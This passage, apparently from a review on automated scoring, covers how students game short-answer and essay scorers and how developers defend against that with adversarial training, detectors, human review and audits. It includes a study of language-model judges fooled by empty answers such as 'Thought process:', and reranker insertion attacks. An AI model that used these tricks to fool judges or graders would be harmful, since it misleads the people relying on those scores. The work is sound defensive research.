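After training on all three strategies, ACTA accepted only 1.7% to 4.1% of the answers that used each one. These rates are close to the roughly 3% of honest wrong answers that it probably accepted before retraining. The rates for summaries and mixed lists are rough, because each is based on only about 175 answers (30% of that type), of which ACTA accepted six or seven.

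This result is unsurprising because ACTA scores answers by similarity. Its retraining data included an average of about 145 strings of question words per exam question, all marked incorrect, and a new string made the same way is likely to resemble one of them.

The second experiment is a better guide to what would happen if students invented a new trick. ACTA rejected at least 93% of summaries and mixed lists, even though neither type was in its training data. But retraining gave no protection against words from the patient description. ACTA accepted 6.7% of them, up slightly from 6.1% before retraining.

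The researchers suggest that training on "strong" examples, those that fool the scorer most often, protects it better than training on weak ones. They write that training on mixed lists markedly improved resistance to the other two strategies. Their figures don't support this for question words, because ACTA accepted 6.7% of question-word answers after training on mixed lists. Its acceptance rate fell most, from 43.5% to 6.7%, when mixed lists were held out and it trained only on the two weaker strategies.

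The amount of training data may explain the pattern better. The researchers had about 25 times as many answers made of question words as either summaries or mixed lists. If they used all the answers from the two training strategies, ACTA had more than 15,000 artificial examples when it was tested on summaries or mixed lists, but only 1,157 when it was tested on question words. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would show whether question words are hard to generalise to or ACTA had too few examples.

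When the question-word strategy was held out, only ridge regression clearly improved on the original rate of 6.1%, lowering it to 4.0%. On mixed lists, it did no better than ACTA alone. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because the paper's tables give the same "before" figures for every model and combination, and those figures are ACTA's. Combining five models might have lowered the rate without any gaming answers in the training data.

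Retraining seems to do little harm to honest students, though the published figures leave some room for doubt. ACTA's F1 on real answers was 0.9845 before retraining and 0.98 in the second experiment. The second figure could be as low as 0.975 before rounding, which would mean roughly 130 more mistakes on a test set of about 10,900 answers if about 65% of the real answers were correct. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't report which students' answers changed marks, although they warn that such training must not penalise legitimate test-taking strategies or varied language, especially from non-native speakers. Long, correct answers that repeat details of the case would be obvious ones to check.

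The researchers acknowledge that ACTA may have become too specialised in the patterns it trained on, and suggest standard ways to limit this, such as stopping training earlier. They also note that all their gaming answers were simulated, so real students may write something different.

### Training an essay scorer on shuffled sentences

*Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe, 2018) presents a way to train a scorer on nonsense without labelling the nonsense zero. They made the nonsense by shuffling the order of sentences in ASAP-AES essays, leaving each sentence intact.

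To detect swapped sentences, a scorer has to compare neighbouring sentences, whereas it can detect shuffled words within a single sentence. If a student writes "Pandas eat bamboo. It grows in China", swapping the sentences leaves "It" with nothing to refer to, but both sentences are still grammatical and true.

A scorer that uses word pairs can become very good at rejecting shuffled words and still miss shuffled sentences. A text of five ten-word sentences has 49 pairs of neighbouring words. Shuffling the sentences keeps at least 45 of them, while shuffling all the words keeps about one on average.

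Farag and colleagues started with an LSTM essay scorer whose weighted kappa was 0.739. When they shuffled the sentences of high-scoring essays, the scorer ranked the original above its shuffled copy only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained a second network alongside the scorer. It looks at three neighbouring sentences at a time, estimates how likely they are to be in their original order, and averages these estimates into a coherence score. The two networks share the vectors that represent words, but they learn from different labels:

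| Training text | Label for the essay score | Label for the coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Real essay | Human mark | Human mark |
| Shuffled essay | Human mark of the original | Zero |

For a shuffled essay, the combined system should therefore predict a high essay score and a low coherence score. If the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold, the system flags the essay and gives it zero. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, an essay with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets zero, while one with 0.9 and 0.8 keeps its 0.9.

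This system ranked originals above their shuffled copies 77% of the time. Kappa fell to 0.724, a change that was not statistically significant, and the system wrongly flagged 0.38% of the real essays, or about 50 of 12,976.

The low rate of false flags is partly due to a cautious threshold, which Farag and colleagues set at the average gap for shuffled essays in their development data. If the gaps were spread evenly around that average, about half of the shuffled essays would go unflagged. The 77% fits this estimate, because catching half the shuffled essays and guessing on the rest would give 75%. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more honest students' essays.

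Farag and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training the scorer to give shuffled essays a score of zero, but kappa fell sharply to 0.449. They had added four shuffled copies of each high-scoring essay to the training data. A scorer that can't tell the copies from the original minimizes squared error by giving all five about a fifth of the original's mark, so the best essays lose most of their marks.

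Ding and colleagues also labelled their shuffled answers zero, but this harmed their model's grading of real answers much less. The model used runs of words, which shuffling breaks up, so it could learn to tell shuffled answers from real ones. Adversarial training seems to need a scorer whose features can distinguish gaming answers from real ones. Otherwise, training on the zeros makes it give good answers lower scores.

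When the two networks didn't share word vectors, the rate of false flags rose from 0.38% to 1%, and the system tended to flag longer essays.

The method should suit short answers only where students write several connected sentences, because it checks windows of three sentences, which a one-sentence answer doesn't contain. Farag and colleagues tested it only on shuffled sentences, so their results don't show whether it would reject other kinds of incoherent text.

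### Does training against one trick stop another?

*Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) added checks for coherence and relevance to the question to an essay scorer. The developers trained these checks on essays with reordered sentences and essays written for other questions, and the scorer then gave low marks to most essays of both kinds. But this is also the BERT scorer that Kabra and colleagues tested, and it gave BABEL essays about 90% of the available marks, so the training had not protected it against other kinds of bad essay.

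Kabra and colleagues also tried adversarial training, with equal numbers of original and altered essays. Human readers had judged how much each kind of change should lower the mark, and the researchers labeled each altered essay with its original mark minus that amount, rather than with zero. For example, essays with damaged grammar lost two points.

They describe the improvement as marginal, even on the kind of change used in training. One of their measures seems to have worsened, since they report that the share of altered essays scoring higher than the originals rose.

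Singla and colleagues later wrote that research had shown adversarial training to be "ineffective" for essay scorers, and turned to separate detectors. But one of the two studies they cite is by Ding and colleagues, who worked on short answers and found adversarial training the most promising of the remedies they tested. Kabra and colleagues' weak results would have supported the claim better.

More recent work on language models has had better results, at least against very simple tricks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that compare an answer with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Many of them accepted answers with no content, such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or just a colon.

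To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write full solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences mostly restate the task, such as "we need to find the mode, median, and average of the donation amounts". The researchers labelled all of these sentences as incorrect, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. They made sure none of the ten empty answers used for testing appeared among the new examples.

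The retrained models accepted almost none of the ten empty answers. On one benchmark, most of the protection came from ordinary training, since a model trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 0.1% of the empty answers. The extra examples made more difference on a harder benchmark, where the model trained without them accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the smaller retrained model. The smaller retrained model also agreed very closely with human judges (kappa 0.90), so the added wrong answers had not made it too strict.

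The training did generalise from opening sentences to punctuation marks and foreign words. But all of these answers are empty, so a model could reject them by learning that an answer must contain some content, and that rule wouldn't catch a keyword string, which has plenty. The training sentences are more like an answer that only restates the question. The method might work well against such answers, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on students' answers.

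Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested more directly whether training against one trick protects a model against others. They studied models that score text for purposes other than grading, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. They trained versions of a reranker against different attacks and tested each version on all of them. Insertion attacks add an unrelated sentence to a relevant text or paste the search query into an irrelevant one. Small-edit attacks swap, delete or duplicate characters and words in an irrelevant text until it ranks first.

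| Training | Unrelated sentence raises the score | Pasted query puts text first | Average number of small edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 3.1% | 122 |
| Against small edits | 23.0% | 3.1% | 270 |
| Against insertions | 0.2% | 0.03% | 112 |
| Several methods combined | 0.3% | 0.03% | 273 |

Each kind of training worked well against its own attack but did nothing against the other. Combining them protected against both, and the combined model was slightly better at its normal task. But when Tamber and colleagues ran similar tests on reward models, which score chatbots' answers, training against insertions also raised the number of small edits needed from 98 to 163. They stress that no method gave perfect protection against any attack.

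For most attacks, their training didn't require a label for the altered text. It applied a penalty only if the change had raised the score:

penalty = max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

If adding ten words from the question raised an answer's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty would be 0.25. If the score stayed the same or fell, there would be no penalty. This could suit padded short answers, because the developer wouldn't have to decide what mark each one deserves or add thousands of zero-scored answers to the data. It wouldn't work as well for a bare keyword string, which has no original answer to compare it with.

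Spam filters have a similar limit. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that a BERT filter trained on a few spam disguises caught others of the same class almost as well as a filter trained on all of them. It did much worse on disguises that worked in a different way.

Among the studies covered here, only the medical one retrained a transformer on gaming answers to short-answer questions and tested it on a strategy left out of its training. As a next step, Khatore and colleagues suggest similar training to teach language models that check answers to refuse to score any response containing conflicting answers. This could work against lists of rival diagnoses, but a string like "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python" contains no conflicting answers.

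## What happens when a detector is put into use?

Researchers test filters and retrained scorers on fixed sets of gaming answers, but test takers can change what they write once a detector lowers their scores. The clearest field evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which universities and governments accept for admissions and visas. Each time Pearson released a new version of its detector, the share of essays it caught jumped and then declined.

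This detector looks for memorised templates, ready-made essays with gaps for the topic. One template that Samant and colleagues found online begins by describing "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that" and then leaves a blank. The text is coherent and its wording is mostly fixed, whereas a keyword string has no fixed wording to match, so the same method wouldn't detect it. But test takers might react to a keyword-string detector as they did to this one.

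### How Pearson detects templates

Pearson keeps a list of known templates and cuts them into pieces, because test takers often mix parts of several templates. The detector compares each short run of words in an essay with these pieces and with the question. It allows for small differences, so changing a letter or two doesn't hide a match.

The detector then counts the words that don't match a template, the words that don't match the question, and the words that match neither. It also records each count as a percentage of the essay. If a 250-word essay has 180 words from templates and another 20 from the question, the remaining 50 words (20%) count as the test taker's own. A random forest uses these six figures to classify the essay as heavily templated or not.

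Samant and colleagues chose this design because a fine-tuned BERT would tend to learn the particular templates in its training data. With a list, Pearson can add a new template without retraining the model.

In a test on 106 essays, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that humans had judged to be heavily templated (58%) and raised no false alarms on the other 51. With so few essays, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. Some of the essays it missed used templates that weren't on the list.

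Human markers also find templates hard to identify. On 4,000 other responses, two readings agreed only 77% of the time on whether the test taker had used one. A marker who sees a template for the first time often takes it for original writing, and recognises it only after reading several near-identical essays. Keyword strings should be easier for people to spot, because a marker can see from a single answer that the words don't form a sentence.

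### Detection rates jumped and then decayed

After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Recent responses and social media confirmed this, with influencers telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed a way to find others automatically. The detection rate spiked again after each later release, then declined.

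Pearson withheld the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the detector lost its effect. They also can't tell how much of each decline came from people who stopped using templates. Some people probably did stop, because the advice online changed. Videos increasingly warned that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score, and that test takers had to address the question and put more than single words into the template's gaps.

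A falling detection rate can therefore mean that a detector is failing or that it has discouraged gaming. The same would be true of a detector for keyword strings, because a student whose list of nouns no longer worked might add verbs to get past it or start trying to answer the question.

### From automatic zeros to human readers

*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that from 2022, Pearson's detectors gave each essay, and each answer to two speaking tasks, a gaming score from 0 to 1. Any response whose gaming score passed a threshold automatically received a mark of zero.

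One speaking template is closer to a keyword string than the essay templates are. To describe a picture, the test taker says "I can see" followed by a colour several times, then does the same with numbers. Some people choose the colours and numbers before they see the picture. Hughes and Clesham say such answers don't score particularly well.

An unfair zero could lower a test taker's score substantially. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay task contributes about 31% of the writing score, and describing images about 31% of the speaking score.

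Pearson checked the essay detector on 2,000 randomly selected essays. Two markers, who couldn't see the gaming scores, agreed on 1,530. The detector had flagged 16 essays that both markers had accepted. Researchers reread these 16, found large amounts of known template text in all of them, and decided that the detector had been right to flag them.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The people who reread the essays knew the detector had flagged them, and the analysis left out the 470 essays on which the markers disagreed, where unfair zeros are most likely. The published rate of 1% is also a share of all 1,530 essays, not just the honest ones. If only half were honest, the 16 flags would be about 2% of honest essays.

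In 2024, Pearson added human markers for the content of the two speaking tasks. Each marker sees a label showing whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming, and a senior marker settles any disagreement between the marker and the machine. Hughes and Clesham explain that the automatic system had to be cautious because people often disagree about borderline cases. In a trial with 998 test takers, speaking scores with and without the human markers correlated at 0.95. But the markers in the trial didn't see the labels, so the trial couldn't show whether the labels improve their judgment or just sway it.

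By 2025, a human and a machine were both scoring content on seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay, with a second human deciding if they differed, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* confirms that a human always reviews the content of these answers before the score is final. About three years earlier, Pearson had let a machine give zeros by itself. Pearson hasn't published figures showing how much more gaming the added human review catches.

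### Retries help honest students and guessers

In the university programming exam, Azad and colleagues tried to protect honest students in a different way, by giving everyone three attempts at the question and letting them appeal to a human afterwards.

As intended, retries allowed every student whose correct first answer the grader had rejected to eventually get credit, and 73% of them needed only a second attempt. Among students who submitted at least one correct answer, the share with credit rose from 93.2% after one attempt to 97.7% after three. But the share with credit also more than doubled, to about a third, among students who never submitted a correct answer.

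Azad and colleagues would probably allow only two attempts next time and deduct 10% to 30% from any credit earned on the second. They also suggest a single attempt with a more lenient grader might work better.

Appeals were less useful. Of the 203 students the grader had marked wrong, 69 appealed, but only four of those 69 had been right. Another three students who had been right didn't appeal. Appeals also can't uncover successful gaming, because students have no reason to challenge credit they didn't earn.

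Instant marks and retries let students search for whatever passes. If a trick works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The medical scorer ACTA originally passed 6.1% of answers made of words copied from the question. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a student would have a 17% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 47% chance in ten. In practice, similar answers tend to fail together, which lowers these chances, but students can also learn from each failure, which raises them.

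Instant marks can also show students which words earn credit. Suppose homework allows unlimited attempts and a list of 16 words earns credit because of one keyword. A student can find the keyword in four more attempts by testing half of the remaining words each time, and can then tell the rest of the class.

Delaying marks makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. PTE test takers usually wait up to two days and receive overall scores, skill scores and a broad profile of their strengths and weaknesses, yet they still figured out that their templates had stopped working. Hughes and Clesham report that some had also learned to speak robotically or imitate a British accent because they wrongly thought the machine scored it higher.

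### How testing programmes handle copied text and nonsense

Large testing programmes use "condition codes" for answers that they can't score normally. The Texas Education Agency published the rules that its scoring engine used in spring 2024:

| What the engine detects | Applies to short answers? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blank answer, refusal such as "I don't know", or mostly Spanish | Yes | Automatic zero |
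| Too few words | One-point questions only | Automatic zero |
| Mostly repeated text | Yes | Automatic zero |
| Mostly copied from the question or passage | No, essays only | Automatic zero |
| Mostly words missing from the training answers | Yes | Expert marks it |
| Unusual score, such as a very short essay with more than the minimum | No, essays only | Expert marks it |
| Resembles answers that humans have coded as unscorable | Yes | Expert marks it |

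These rules give humans a smaller role than an earlier public description did. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers and mentions no exceptions.

A keyword string on a two-point reading question would probably trigger none of these codes. It isn't blank or repetitive, its words are familiar, and this type of question has no minimum length or copying rule. The last filter in the table might catch it, but Texas had too few examples to train that filter for most questions. If the filter didn't catch it, a human would see the string only if the engine's confidence in its score was low or the answer was in the random sample of about 10%. About 28% of short answers went to a human, whose mark was final.

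Florida has handled suspicious essays more cautiously. *When Students Copy*, an undated slide deck from the Florida Department of Education, explains that essays in grades 8 and 9 received one machine score and one human score. If the engine detected a problem such as copied or repeated text, two humans scored the essay instead. The department also posted an annotated example of copied text to show schools what the rule meant.

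Rules also differ on how much credit an answer loses. On California's interim tests, a short answer with any condition code scores zero, according to ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes*. In Ohio, an off-topic essay can still earn marks for language conventions (Ohio Department of Education, 2018).

### How common are keyword strings in real exams?

No source covered here reports a measured rate of keyword strings in a real exam. Hughes and Clesham call memorised responses "by far the most prevalent gaming strategy" on Pearson's test, but give no figure. Of Samant and colleagues' 4,000 double-read responses, 71% contained templates according to the first reading. That figure can't be treated as a rate for the whole test, because they don't say how they selected the responses.

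The random sample in Texas contained about 635,000 short answers. Before comparing machine and human marks, the agency excluded answers with condition codes, which seems to have removed about 5,500, or 0.9%. Markers must therefore have rarely used the code for answers not written in prose, on roughly 0.9% of the sample at most. The share could be far lower, because answers with unfamiliar words could account for nearly all of the exclusions.

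Keyword strings could still be more common than that code, because a marker might give a list of words zero instead of the code, or one mark if it seemed to contain part of the answer. Texas could find out how common they are by asking markers to record them separately.

### What can an exam board do?

Human review of flagged answers mainly protects honest students, who may receive most of the flags when gaming is rare. It can't catch keyword strings that no filter flags.

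Human rescoring can change whether a student passes. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that one high school submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven of those students went from failing the English exam to passing. The school may have chosen the tests most likely to improve, so these figures don't give the engine's error rate.

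Texas charges for a requested rescore unless the score changes. Since December 2025, it has also automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*.

Random audits can find gaming that filters miss. If one answer in 1,000 is a keyword string, a board would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 10% audit would correct only about a tenth of the cases, but it would show whether the problem was big enough to justify doing more.

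*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, a study of medical education, suggests that teachers check low-scoring or randomly selected exams. Checking low scores helps students whom the machine has marked too harshly. Successful gaming produces high scores, so a board looking for it should also check some high-scoring answers.

Some rules for scoring multiple answers are aimed at students who list guesses. On some of Pearson's multiple-choice questions, test takers gain a point for each correct option they select and lose one for each wrong option, with a minimum score of zero. Pearson says this discourages them from selecting everything. If short answers were scored the same way, naming one correct and one wrong diagnosis would earn nothing, and listing four correct treatments and one wrong one would earn three marks out of four.

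A machine applying this rule would have to split the list and mark each item separately, but ACTA turns the whole answer into one vector. A simpler option is to ask for one answer and provide a box for only one. Neither approach would stop a string of relevant nouns that contains no wrong answers.

Question design can help with those strings. "Name three things that pandas and koalas have in common" invites a list, while "Explain how the pandas' diet makes them similar to koalas" requires the student to connect the facts. Hughes and Clesham also call for tasks that are harder to game, but they expect motivated test takers to eventually learn to game those too.

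A question that requires students to connect ideas helps only if the marker checks for the connection, and a scorer that adds up credit for individual words does not.
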